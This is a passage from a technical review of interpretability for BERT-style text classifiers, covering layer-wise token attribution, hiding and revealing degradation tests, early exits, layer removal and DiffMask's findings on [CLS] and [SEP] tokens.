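At layer 0 (the embeddings, before any attention), each score belongs to one token. In higher layers, every hidden state mixes information from multiple tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in the smaller BERT by taking the gradient of each hidden state with respect to each input token. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% of the total after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. After layer 12, some other token contributed more than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

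Hou and Castanon try to undo the mixing with the language-model head, the small network that predicts masked tokens during pre-training. Given a hidden state, this head assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. They apply it to the states after layer $l$ and keep only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text. If $D_{ij}$ is the probability of token $i$ given the state at position $j$, the token's attribution score is

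$$s_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j D_{ij}\,a_{l,j}\Big)$$

In an invented two-word example, "moving film", the position of "moving" scores 2 and the position of "film" scores 4, because attention has carried evidence there. From the state at the first position, the head gives "moving" a probability of 0.8 and "film" 0.1. From the state at the second, it gives them 0.5 and 0.3. The mapping reverses the order of the position scores, since "moving" now scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.6 and "film" scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.4.

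The formula has one row per distinct token, so a word that occurs twice gets the same score both times. The paper's pseudocode differs from the formula by applying the ReLU to each position's contribution before summing the contributions, so negative evidence at one position can't cancel positive evidence at another. The two versions can therefore rank the same words differently.

A bigger worry is that $D_{ij}$ may reflect which token belongs at a position, rather than the influence of token $i$ on the hidden state, as Hou and Castanon interpret it. Pre-training teaches the head to predict the token that belongs at each position. A head that did this perfectly would give "film" a probability near 1 at the position of "film", even if most of the evidence there came from "moving", and the mapping would then change nothing. In practice, a token can be identifiable from a hidden state even when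 it contributes little to that state. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer with a trained linear map, although a token's own share of its state there was only about a tenth.

### The two games

Hou and Castanon call their removal tests the Hiding Game and the Revealing Game. According to their main text, the Hiding Game masks the least important tokens first, replacing them with [MASK] and blocking attention to them. The Revealing Game starts from a fully masked text and restores the most important tokens first. They leave padding out of the token count, but don't specify whether the opening and closing markers could be masked.

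Both games track accuracy, the share of texts that the model classifies correctly, whereas most degradation tests track a probability. In a two-class task, accuracy doesn't change if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a correct classification into an error. Accuracy also depends on the true labels, so hiding words that misled the model can raise it.

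Each game is summarized by the area under its accuracy curve. A larger area is better in the Revealing Game, since a few top tokens should be enough for a correct answer. For the Hiding Game, the paper's table marks a smaller area as better, which contradicts the main text. If the least important tokens are hidden first, a good ranking should keep accuracy high for as long as possible.

In the original version of the game, described in *Visualizing and Quantifying Discriminative Features for Face Recognition*, Castañón and Byrne hid the least important pixels of photographs first. With the best of six methods, the network still identified more than 80% of the faces after they hid 70% of the pixels. Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) describe the game the same way in *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, where higher accuracy is better.

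The numbers show which rule Hou and Castanon must have used. Let $A(f)$ be the accuracy when only the top share $f$ of the tokens is visible. The Revealing Game goes through these texts from $f=0$ to $f=1$. Hiding the least important tokens first goes through the same texts backwards, because hiding the bottom 70% leaves the top 30%. The two areas would then have to be equal, apart from small differences in which steps each game records:

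$$\int_0^1 A(f)\,df=\int_0^1 A(1-g)\,dg$$

Layer 7's areas on SST-2 are far apart, at 0.867 for revealing and 0.609 for hiding. The hiding area is also far below the 0.770 for random order, so layer 7's ranking would be very poor under the main text's rule. The paper's appendix describes the opposite rule, in which the most important tokens are hidden first and a better method reduces accuracy faster, giving a lower area. This fits both the table and the discussion of the results, so the main text's description is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps carried over from the work on faces.

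Read this way, the Revealing Game is a close relative of sufficiency, and the Hiding Game of comprehensiveness.

### Areas under the curve

Hou and Castanon used the 872 validation sentences of SST-2 and the 7,600 test items of AG News, which has four classes. Layer 0 in the table is plain Grad-CAM on the embeddings, and the other layers use the mapping through the language-model head. Among the competing methods, occlusion blanks out three tokens at a time, and Shapley values average a token's effect on the output over many random orders of adding tokens.

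| Dataset | Source of the token order | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Random | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| SST-2 | Layer 0 | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| SST-2 | Layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| SST-2 | Layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| SST-2 | Layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| SST-2 | Layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 |
| AG News | Random | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| AG News | Layer 0 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
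| AG News | Layer 6 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| AG News | Layer 8 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| AG News | Layer 9 | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| AG News | Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| AG News | Integrated gradients | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| AG News | Shapley values | 0.905 | 0.567 |

On SST-2, layer 7 beats layer 0 by 0.070 in one game and 0.104 in the other. These differences are large, given that guessing gets about half the answers right in a two-class task. Layer 7 also beats the best competing method, integrated gradients, which scored 0.804 and 0.756. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the competing methods on SST-2 explained a larger RoBERTa, whose higher starting accuracy raises its hiding area regardless of how the tokens are ranked.

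On AG News, all the methods were applied to the smaller RoBERTa, though to separately trained copies. Layer 6 nearly matched the best methods at revealing but was 0.172 behind Shapley values at hiding. Hou and Castanon point out that several competing methods, including LIME, have an advantage because they also work by changing tokens, and that these methods need many passes through the model. That advantage can't fully explain the results, since LIME did worse than layer 6 in both games (0.851 and 0.792), although it had only 25 samples per text.

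Hou and Castanon offer another reason to discount the Shapley result. They listed the 50 most important tokens for each news class and counted the tokens that pairs of classes shared. For "World" and "Sports", the Shapley lists shared 20 tokens and the layer 6 lists shared none. They suggest that shared tokens hold the text together, so removing them disrupts the model without removing evidence for a class. But the 20 include "Tuesday", "yesterday" and "Reuters", which do little to hold a sentence together. If the classifier relies on such words for both classes, a faithful explanation should list them for both. Low overlap makes an explanation easier to understand, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

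### Whether later layers matter more

The best layers are in the middle of the network, though Hou and Castanon call them "later". They argue that the gradient at layer 7 passes only through layers 8 to 12, so the score leaves out task-irrelevant information from the layers below. However, the score multiplies this gradient by the hidden state after layer 7, which layers 1 to 7 produced. If leaving out more of the network helped, layers 10 and 11 should do even better, but neither is among the best on either dataset. As in the BERT sweep, the games remove tokens at the input and run all twelve layers on the rest, so they test token orders.

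The middle layers may produce better token orders simply because the gradient estimate is more accurate there. The gradient treats everything above the chosen layer as linear. This approximation covers twelve layers from layer 0 but only five from layer 7, so the estimate probably improves with depth even if the layers are equally important. Layer 0, the baseline, also doesn't use the language-model head, and the paper's tables contain no score for layer 7 without it. Some of layer 7's lead may therefore come from the head's mapping.

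The mapping probably works better at some layers than at others. Pre-training fits the language-model head to the last layer only. Hou and Castanon justify using it lower down by arguing that each layer outputs roughly a weighted combination of its inputs, so all hidden states lie in the same space, and that fine-tuning changes the weights very little. But two layers can both output 768 numbers and encode information in them differently. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) applied the head of 24-layer BERT directly to its hidden states. In the first ten layers, the head's top prediction almost never matched the model's final one. A linear map trained for each layer raised the match rate to between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and on how strict the criterion for a match was. The early states therefore contained usable information that the head couldn't decode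 directly.

Their test covered only [MASK] positions, and ordinary words may be easier to decode. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states stay close to their input embeddings up to about layer 4. Still, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that decoding the middle layers of other language models with the final head systematically favours some tokens. In Hou and Castanon's formula, such a bias would raise the scores of the favoured tokens at every position. If the head assigns most of its probability at a position to tokens that don't occur in the text, that position contributes little to the ranking.

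The top layers have a different problem, which is that a classifier's hidden states there may no longer identify their tokens. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that models trained to predict masked tokens partly lose a token's identity in the middle layers and rebuild it in the top two, which a classifier does not need to do. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed the word "ashamed" through a BERT trained on film reviews. The closest vocabulary entry to its hidden state was "ashamed" up to layer 9, but [SEP] from layer 10 onwards. This is one word in one review, though most other positions in that review were just as unrecognisable after the last layer. At layer 12 of RoBERTa, where only the opening marker has a gradient, the ranking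 depends entirely on which of the text's words the head would predict at that marker.

A layer can therefore do well because it contains evidence about the class and its states are still easy to translate into words. The middle layers may be the best compromise between the two. Conti and colleagues give more weight to ease of translation and recommend the first layers for explanations, the opposite of Hou and Castanon's advice.

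The order of the layers isn't stable either. Layer 7 is the best on SST-2, but on AG News layers 6, 8 and 9 are all on the list and layer 7 isn't. Layer 8 can't recover evidence that layer 7 has lost, so the dip at layer 7 must come from the scores or the mapping. When Hou and Castanon replaced Grad-CAM with a plain gradient score on AG News, layer 6 still beat layer 0 in both games (0.891 against 0.883 for revealing, 0.716 against 0.765 for hiding), but layer 7 did worse than layer 0 in both (0.847 for revealing, 0.774 for hiding). On SST-2, the plain gradient gave layer 7 the best revealing area and layer 5 the best hiding area, the latter by only 0.002.

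Small gaps like this one may be due to chance. With 872 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy can reach 0.017, and the Grad-CAM scores of layers 6 and 7 differ by less than that in both games. Hou and Castanon also chose the layers for their main figures using results on the same texts, which makes the best layers look slightly better than they are. The remaining layers appear only as curves in the appendix.

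Other evidence makes it doubtful that the lower layers add mostly noise. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which introduces another method for scoring tokens from hidden states, found that the method explained text classifiers better as it combined more layers. Using all the layers gave an AOPC 1.52 times that of the second-to-last layer alone.

### Comparison with the BERT sweep

The two layer rankings agree in part. Jiang and colleagues got their best token orders for BERT from layers 8, 9 and 1. Layer 8 is also on both of Hou and Castanon's lists for RoBERTa, and layer 9 is on the one for AG News. The single layer shared with the SST-2 list means little, because random picks of three and four layers out of twelve would have at least one in common about three quarters of the time. Sharing two layers with the AG News list is less likely by chance, about one in eight. Layer 1 is on neither RoBERTa list,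 and layer 7, the best-scoring layer on SST-2, is not on the BERT list. Almost everything else differs between the experiments, and any of these differences could move the peak: BERT and RoBERTa had different pre-training, one sweep used whole reviews and the other sentences or short news items, the scores came from noise masks in one and gradients in the other, and the curves tracked probability in one and accuracy in the other. Neither team ran both methods on the same model, which would help to show whether the middle-layer peak comes from the network or the scoring method.

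## Skipping layers or stopping early as a direct test of layers

The layer rankings for BERT and RoBERTa came from removing words at the input while every layer kept running. Finding out what a layer contributes requires changing the layer itself. Researchers do this in three ways, which give different information:

| Intervention | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Attach a classifier after layer 9 and ignore the later layers | Whether that classifier can get the answer from the hidden states after layer 9 |
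| Delete layer 9 from the finished model | Whether the model, as trained, depends on layer 9 |
| Delete layer 9 and retrain the rest | Whether the other layers can learn to do without it |

### Early exits in DeeBERT

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, wanted to make BERT faster, so they added a small classifier after every layer to let easy texts stop early. They trained the model in two stages. First they fine-tuned BERT as usual, with only the final classifier. Then they froze all those weights and trained the other eleven classifiers by minimising the sum of their losses:

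$$\sum_{i=1}^{11}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}H\big(y,f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $f_i(x)$ is the output of the classifier after layer $i$, and $H$ is its cross-entropy with the correct label $y$. Freezing the layers protects the final classifier, because training would otherwise adjust them for all twelve classifiers at once.

A new text then passes through the layers one at a time. After each layer, the program computes the entropy of the probabilities from that layer's classifier, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, and stops if the entropy is below a threshold $S$. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20, while 0.60 and 0.40 have an entropy of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.3, the program would stop in the first case and continue to the next layer in the second.

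On SST-2, this cut BERT's running time by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, from 93.6%. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 0.8 points when running time was cut by 25%, and by 3.9 points when it was cut by 37%. But a low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that after layer 4, the 24-layer BERT gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of examples in a question-answering task.

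Xin and colleagues also stopped every text at the same layer and plotted the accuracy for each layer, without printing the numbers. BERT's accuracy rose fairly steadily with depth, although layer 11 added nothing on SST-2. RoBERTa's barely rose over the first few layers, then rose quickly and levelled off before BERT's did. In the larger versions of both models, the last several layers added little.

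Jiang and colleagues cite these results to support their layer sweep, writing that stopping at layer 8 or 9 is not much worse than running all of BERT. Three of the four researchers also worked on DeeBERT. The text of *DeeBERT* doesn't single out those two layers, so the claim presumably comes from its plots.

### What a classifier can read may come from earlier layers

A classifier attached after layer 9 depends on all nine layers, so high accuracy there means that layers 1 to 9 together account for most of the model's accuracy and layers 10 to 12 add little. It doesn't show how much layer 9 itself contributes. A better measure would be the gain in accuracy between the exits after layers 8 and 9. But if stopping after layer 8 is already almost as accurate as running the whole model, that gain must be small, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt that layer 9 contributes much.

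*VRLLM* (2026), which turns a language model into a classifier for tabular data, gives a direct example of late layers depending on early ones. Linear classifiers attached to the unmodified model became steadily more accurate with depth. Disabling the feed-forward part of either of the first two layers made accuracy level off within two or three layers, well below its usual final value.

Information can also be readable at a position without affecting the answer from that position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a twelve-layer image transformer that counts objects. By the middle layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the [CLS] state with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing that state with one from an image with a different count changed the model's answer only when done in the final layers. A plausible reason is that, in earlier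 layers, other positions were still sending information to [CLS] that could override the replacement.

Exit accuracy also depends on how the exits were trained. *RomeBERT* (Geng, Gao and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT's layers and all the exits together, using the final exit's predictions as extra targets for the earlier exits. Performance at the first three exits rose by nearly 20% on MNLI and on a duplicate-question task. The architecture was the same, but the training had made the answer available in earlier layers.

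DeeBERT's last exit is BERT's ordinary classification head, which uses only the [CLS] state. If the other exits do too, their accuracy shows how much evidence has reached [CLS] by each layer. The BERT sweep instead ranked words by the states at their own positions.

### Dropping layers and retraining

In *CascadeBERT*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared DeeBERT with the simpler method of keeping only BERT's first few layers, adding a classifier and retraining them. The table shows accuracy on MNLI's matched test set, where the full model scored 84.6%.

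| Layers run per text | DeeBERT (average number of layers) | First layers, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| About 4 | 63.2 | 75.8 |
| About 3 | 55.8 | 74.8 |

After retraining, three layers come within ten points of the full model on this task, although the early-exit results suggest that three layers are far too few. This gap does not appear in every comparison, since DeeBERT did slightly better on SST-2 at about four layers (88.8 against 87.5).

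Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, tested which layers to drop. They took layers out of BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet, and then fine-tuned the rest for three epochs on seven language tasks. When they dropped four or six layers, removing them from the top worked best. Removing them from the bottom was the worst choice for every model. These are the scores with and without the top six layers:

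| Task | BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 6 layers | RoBERTa, 12 layers | RoBERTa, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.43 | 90.25 | 92.20 | 91.97 |
| MNLI | 84.04 | 81.13 | 86.44 | 84.44 |
| QNLI | 91.12 | 87.63 | 91.73 | 90.00 |
| QQP | 91.07 | 90.35 | 90.48 | 90.91 |
| STS-B | 88.79 | 88.45 | 89.87 | 88.92 |
| RTE | 67.87 | 64.98 | 68.95 | 64.62 |
| MRPC | 87.99 | 80.15 | 88.48 | 85.78 |

BERT lost 2.91 points on average. The paper gives RoBERTa's average loss as 0.89, but that figure matches only the first five tasks in the table. The average over all seven is 1.64, so RoBERTa's advantage is smaller than the reported average suggests. The last two tasks have only 277 and 408 test examples, so their losses are uncertain.

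Layers 8 and 9, which gave the best token orders in the BERT sweep, look rather dispensable in Sajjad and colleagues' experiments. When they dropped only two layers from BERT, dropping 9 and 11 did better on every task than dropping 11 and 12, which lowered scores by 1.33 points on average. They also measured how similar the [CLS] state was before and after each layer, and at one threshold, layers 3, 5, 8 and 9 changed it least. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a layer can leave [CLS] unchanged and still change the states of the words, and retraining may have let the other layers compensate. Dropping layers 3, 5, 8 and 9 together also worked badly, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to the low layers among them.

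### Layer removal in current models

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) ran all three interventions on Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses between named options. Deleting the top six layers without retraining changed 0.9% of its decisions on texts like those it was trained on, and 9.1% on questions from public benchmarks. Deleting low layers did much more damage.

Removing layers affected the model's probabilities more than its decisions. With six layers removed, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling the outputs with a single number reduced the gap to 3.6%. This matters for comparisons with degradation tests, most of which track a probability, because a layer can have a large effect on the probability and almost none on the answer.

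Retraining again reduced the effect of deleting layers. Removing twelve changed 44% of decisions on familiar kinds of text, but only 9% after Khan and Tiwari briefly trained the shortened model to imitate the original. On the public benchmarks, 45% of decisions still differed after this training, so the remaining layers had learned to compensate mainly on the kind of text used in retraining.

Large language models also have many layers that seem dispensable one at a time. In LLaMA-2-7B, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that 21 of 31 layers could each go with a rise of less than 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But these results do not add up across layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 shortened versions of four models, removing layers mostly in pairs. In each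 model, three to five pairs were critical, meaning that removing one pair alone more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the first pairs. Among the others, removing two neighbouring pairs $i$ and $j$ typically raised the loss by more than the two separate increases combined:

$$c(\{i,j\})>c(\{i\})+c(\{j\})$$

Even direct removal therefore doesn't produce a single ranking of layers, because the best layers to remove depend on what else is missing and on whether the gaps are repaired. With four or more pairs removed and no repair, the best choice was always to spread the gaps through the network. When Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to stand in for the missing layers, the best choice became one continuous block, sometimes with a second gap.

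The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that a shortened Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification after retraining, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. On school mathematics problems, removing layers cut its accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining on such problems raised it only to 51.5%. So a layer that seems redundant in a sentiment classifier could be essential for arithmetic.

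Removing layers can also change the scores of explanations. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers but kept the feed-forward parts, then measured the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations. On yes-or-no questions, removing one attention layer from Llama-3 8B left accuracy almost unchanged (0.821 to 0.820), but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four attention layers removed, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342. This recovery makes it hard to attribute the fall to a lasting loss of the first removed layer's function. The results do show that accuracy and removal-test scores can change independently.

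### Following a small change through BERT

Conti and colleagues changed the input slightly and left the layers intact. Using a BERT classifier trained on film reviews, they replaced one token at a time in each of 500 film reviews with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, measured by cosine similarity of the token vectors. For each review they kept the five replacements that changed the input vectors least, and measured the distance between the original and altered hidden states after each of the twelve layers.

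The average distance grew with depth, except at the last layer, where it fell. The distance also varied more between reviews in the deeper layers. Conti and colleagues suggest that the last layer behaves differently because fine-tuning adapts it to the classification task. They cite these results in arguing for basing explanations on the first layers, which they consider more robust to small changes.

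The experiment supports part of this, because a late hidden state is harder to trace back to a single word if a small change at one word spreads and grows. But stability does not establish faithfulness, since the input vectors, before any layer has run, are even more stable and contain nothing about how the model combines "not" and "good". The selected replacements were also mostly punctuation marks and numbers, which rarely decide whether a review is positive. Conti and colleagues compared hidden states, not predictions or explanations, so they did not test whether scores from layer 1 identify the words that the classifier used.

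The removal studies also favour the early layers, but for a different reason. Later layers build on the early layers' output, so the early layers would be important to the computation even if their states gave poor token rankings.

### A layer that only copies its input

An invented example separates the two properties completely. In the notation that Su and colleagues use, a layer adds an update $f$ to the states it receives. Suppose that layer 9 of a twelve-layer classifier always adds zero:

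$$h_9=h_8+f_9(h_8)=h_8$$

If layer 9 leaves its input unchanged, layer 10 receives the same states with or without it, so deleting layer 9 changes no predictions. Tropeano and colleagues choose which layers to remove by an importance score of one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and layer 9 would score zero.

A layer that passes its input through unchanged can still produce an excellent token ranking. Its hidden states are identical to the previous layer's, and so are the gradients of the class score with respect to them, so every position gets the same Grad-CAM score after both layers.

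The classifier calls "a dull but moving film" positive with a probability of 0.90. After layer 8, the evidence is still at the position of "moving", and the scores give the good word order from the earlier example, with an AOPC of 0.512. Layer 9 copies the states, so it gives the same order, degradation curve and AOPC.

Now suppose that layer 10 moves the evidence to [CLS], and that the later layers don't use the words' states. The gradient for every word is then zero after layer 10, so the words' scores tie. An arbitrary tie-break happens to give the worse order, with an AOPC of 0.318. But skipping layer 10 keeps the evidence from reaching the classification head, and the probability drops to, say, 0.50.

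| | Layer 9 (copies) | Layer 10 (moves evidence to [CLS]) |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC of the layer's token order | 0.512 | 0.318 |
| Probability of "positive", full model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after deleting the layer | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The degradation test places layer 9 well above layer 10, although deleting layer 9 changes nothing and deleting layer 10 leaves the classifier guessing.

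## Removing [CLS] and [SEP] at the input and inside the network

In that invented classifier, the evidence about the film ended up at [CLS], although the [CLS] input token is the same in every text. A special token's hidden state can therefore be essential even when the token is worthless as an input. A degradation test removes tokens before the first layer runs, so it can't separate the effect of losing the input from the effect of losing the hidden state.

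*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) separated removal at the input from removal inside the network, using a method called DiffMask (for "differentiable masking"). A BERT sentiment classifier did not need [CLS] and [SEP] as inputs, but the hidden states at those two positions were the most important.

### Learning which tokens the model can spare

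DiffMask attaches a small network, the interpreter, to a finished classifier whose weights stay fixed. The classifier first runs on the full text. For the embeddings and for each layer, the interpreter has its own small classifier, which takes in the hidden state at a position together with the token's input vector. It then casts a vote $v_i^{(k)}$ on token $i$ at layer $k$, where 1 means keep and 0 means drop. The mask for layer $l$ multiplies all the votes so far:

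$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{l}v_i^{(k)}$$

A single zero at any layer up to $l$ is enough to drop the token. DiffMask then runs the classifier again from the start, on the masked input

$$\hat{x}_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

Here $b$ is a baseline vector that DiffMask learns along with the interpreter and uses to replace every dropped token. De Cao and colleagues prefer it to a vector of zeros because zeros may be meaningful input to the model.

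Training looks for the smallest set of tokens that keeps the output close to the original:

$$\min_{\phi,b}\sum_{x}\#\{i:z_i\neq 0\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(y\,\|\,\hat{y})\le m$$

The interpreter's weights are $\phi$, the classifier's outputs for the full and masked texts are $y$ and $\hat{y}$, and $m$ is the margin. In practice the constraint becomes a penalty whose weight rises while the divergence is above $m$ and falls when it is below.

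Counting the kept tokens gives no usable gradient, so during training the votes are drawn at random from a distribution that sometimes produces exact zeros but still allows gradients. The zeros must be exact because even a mask value of 0.01 would let some information through. A token's attribution score is the probability that its mask is not zero.

For sentiment, the margin was a generous 0.5. If a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, masking can lower it to about 0.43 before the divergence reaches 0.5. In the example "a dull but moving film", deleting all five words left a probability of 0.50, a divergence of only 0.37. If masking had the same effect, DiffMask could mask the whole review and stay within the margin.

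A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states. The classifier runs normally up to layer $l$, the method replaces some of the states there, and the remaining layers run on the result:

$$\hat{h}_i^{(l)}=z_i^{(l)}h_i^{(l)}+(1-z_i^{(l)})\,b^{(l)}$$

Each layer has its own baseline, and the votes of different layers are no longer multiplied together. The results show at which positions layer $l$ holds information that later layers need.

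### Hindsight bias

A more obvious approach, called erasure, is to search each text for the largest set of tokens that can be removed without changing the prediction. This takes a lot of computation because a 25-word sentence has more than 33 million subsets, and De Cao and colleagues ran exact searches only on sentences up to that length. Erasure also has a deeper problem, which they call hindsight bias. The model may have used a token even if removing it doesn't change the prediction.

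They demonstrate this with a small network that counts digits. It receives a query, such as "8 and 1", and a sequence of up to ten digits, and predicts whether the sequence has more 8s than 1s. It is right more than 99% of the time. For the sequence 8 3 8 8 5 1, erasure keeps only a single 8, because a sequence of one 8 also has more 8s than 1s. But a network that relied on a single 8 could not be right 99% of the time, so this one must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

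The correct explanation is known here because the network is simple enough to inspect. Each hidden state in its first layer has two numbers, and when De Cao and colleagues plotted the states, a straight line separated the digits in the query from all others. The first layer therefore picks out the relevant digits and the next one counts them, so a correct explanation should give equal scores to the states of all the 8s and 1s. DiffMask's scores matched this almost exactly, with an average divergence of 0.00. The divergence was 0.18 for the information bottleneck and 0.27 for both exact erasure and integrated gradients.

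DiffMask also showed at which layer the network separates the digits that matter from the rest. It kept every digit when it used only the input vectors. When it used the first layer's output, which combines each digit with the query, it dropped everything except the 8s and 1s.

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, describe hindsight bias as a form of overfitting to one example. They used a similar task in which a graph network compares the numbers of edges of two colours. Erasure kept only 16.7% of the relevant edges, and no irrelevant ones. Their own masking method kept 26.2% of the relevant edges when they fitted it to each example separately, and 100% when they trained one masking function on the whole dataset. A shared function can't be fitted to one example's answer, and it uses only what the network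 has computed by that layer, so its choice of edges can't be based on the final prediction.

Hindsight bias affects sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores differently. In the sequence 8 3 8 8 5 1, keeping only the first 8 gives perfect sufficiency. Removing it leaves two 8s and one 1, so the answer doesn't change and comprehensiveness should be low. Reporting both scores would reveal the bias in this explanation.

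DiffMask scores the 1 as high as the 8s because the network used it. But removing the 1 strengthens the case for "more 8s", so a test that removes the top-ranked tokens first favours putting the 1 last, below the irrelevant 3 and 5. A ranking that correctly identifies the tokens the model used can therefore score worse than one based on how much each token supported the answer.

One weakness of DiffMask is that a learned mask can also carry information. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that a network trained to select features can make the prediction itself and encode it in the choice of features it keeps. The paper criticizes methods that train the selecting and predicting networks together. DiffMask keeps the classifier fixed, which makes such an encoding harder to learn, but it still learns the baseline vector. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks and baselines to one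 text at a time, the method masked every hidden state at every layer, because the baselines alone could reproduce that text's answer. Sharing the baselines across the dataset prevents this, because one vector can't store a different answer for each text.

### Special tokens in the sentiment classifier

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a twelve-layer BERT trained on sentences from film reviews (SST). The F1 score combines precision and recall.

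| What DiffMask masked | Share masked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 37.9% |
| Input tokens | 46.3% | 38.3% |
| Hidden states | 67.6% | 38.9% |

The scores are low for a sentiment classifier, probably because the task was harder than the two-class SST-2. The validation set had 1,101 sentences, compared with 872 in SST-2, which suggests that it included neutral sentences and finer grades of opinion. Masking didn't lower F1, so the model's overall performance didn't depend on the dropped tokens and states. The result is weaker evidence about individual texts, because if gains and losses cancel out, F1 can stay the same even when many predictions change.

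Determiners, pronouns, punctuation, [CLS] and [SEP] could be removed from the input, but adjectives and nouns had to stay. Among the hidden states, however, those at [CLS] and [SEP] were kept through more layers than those at any part of speech.

Both results make sense for [CLS]. As an input, it can only mark a position, and De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can identify the markers' positions without it. But its hidden state accumulates the information that the classification head uses.

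The last layer is a useful check because the classification head uses only the final [CLS] state. That state should always get the highest score in this layer. It did for 99% of the validation sentences with DiffMask and 71% with the information bottleneck.

DiffMask also never deletes the [CLS] position. It replaces the usual starting vector there with the baseline vector, but the position still receives information from other tokens through attention, and the classification head still uses its final state. Deleting [CLS] from the text would shift every other token one position earlier, and the head would use the final state of whichever token came first. The DiffMask result therefore doesn't justify deleting [CLS] in a degradation test.

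The split between input and state is even clearer in Laya, a recent encoder that chooses between named options. Laya puts an identical [MASK] token in front of each option and computes the option's score at that marker. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) swapped the option names so that each stood next to the wrong description, then copied hidden states from a run with the original names into the run with the swapped ones. Copying the markers' states after layer 16 of 28, or later, undid the effect of the swap. Copying the states of the descriptions or the question did nothing. The markers are interchangeable as inputs, but their states determine the choice from the middle of the network onwards.

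### Needed because the head uses it

A model can need the [CLS] state even when other positions hold much of the same evidence. In *PoWER-BERT*, Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) took a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 and gave its head the final state from other positions instead of [CLS]. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, from 92.43%. They also found that hidden states in a text become more alike with depth, and that removing a single one matters less in later layers.

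This suggests another reason why the last layers gave poor token orders in the BERT sweep. The evidence may spread to every position as well as collecting at [CLS]. If the states at "moving" and "film" are nearly the same by layer 12, no scoring method can extract much from them about which word mattered.

[CLS] is therefore special largely because of how the classification head is designed. *AdapLeR* (2022), which speeds up BERT by dropping hidden states between layers, always keeps [CLS] for this reason. Models that generate text produce their answer at the last token instead, and *KVComm* (2025) reports that in two Llama models the last token's hidden state is the most critical in the later layers.

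### Separators in question answering

De Cao and colleagues got a different result on SQuAD, where the 24-layer BERT has to mark the answer to a question in a given passage. SQuAD is a question-answering task rather than a classification task, and the output depends on the states at all the passage positions, not only on [CLS].

Here the separators also mattered as inputs, and DiffMask kept their hidden states through every layer except the last. Punctuation mattered too, and DiffMask usually kept it until after layer 17. De Cao and colleagues explain that punctuation marks sentence boundaries, which helps locate an answer but not judge sentiment. The separator likewise shows where the question ends and the passage begins.

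On this task, the model kept its original answer more than 90% of the time, even when DiffMask masked more than 95% of the tokens.

Whether a separator matters as an input may therefore depend on whether the task needs the boundary between segments. A sentiment classifier reads one segment, so its [SEP] only marks the end. MNLI and RTE have two segments, like SQuAD, so the first [SEP] could well matter there, but De Cao and colleagues did not test a two-segment classification task.

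In a degradation test, a flat curve after removing [SEP] is not evidence that the model makes little use of that position. If the test masks only the input vector, the model can still use the position in all twelve layers. Deleting the token removes the marker, the position and any information that would have accumulated there, so the curve can't show which of these losses caused a drop in performance.

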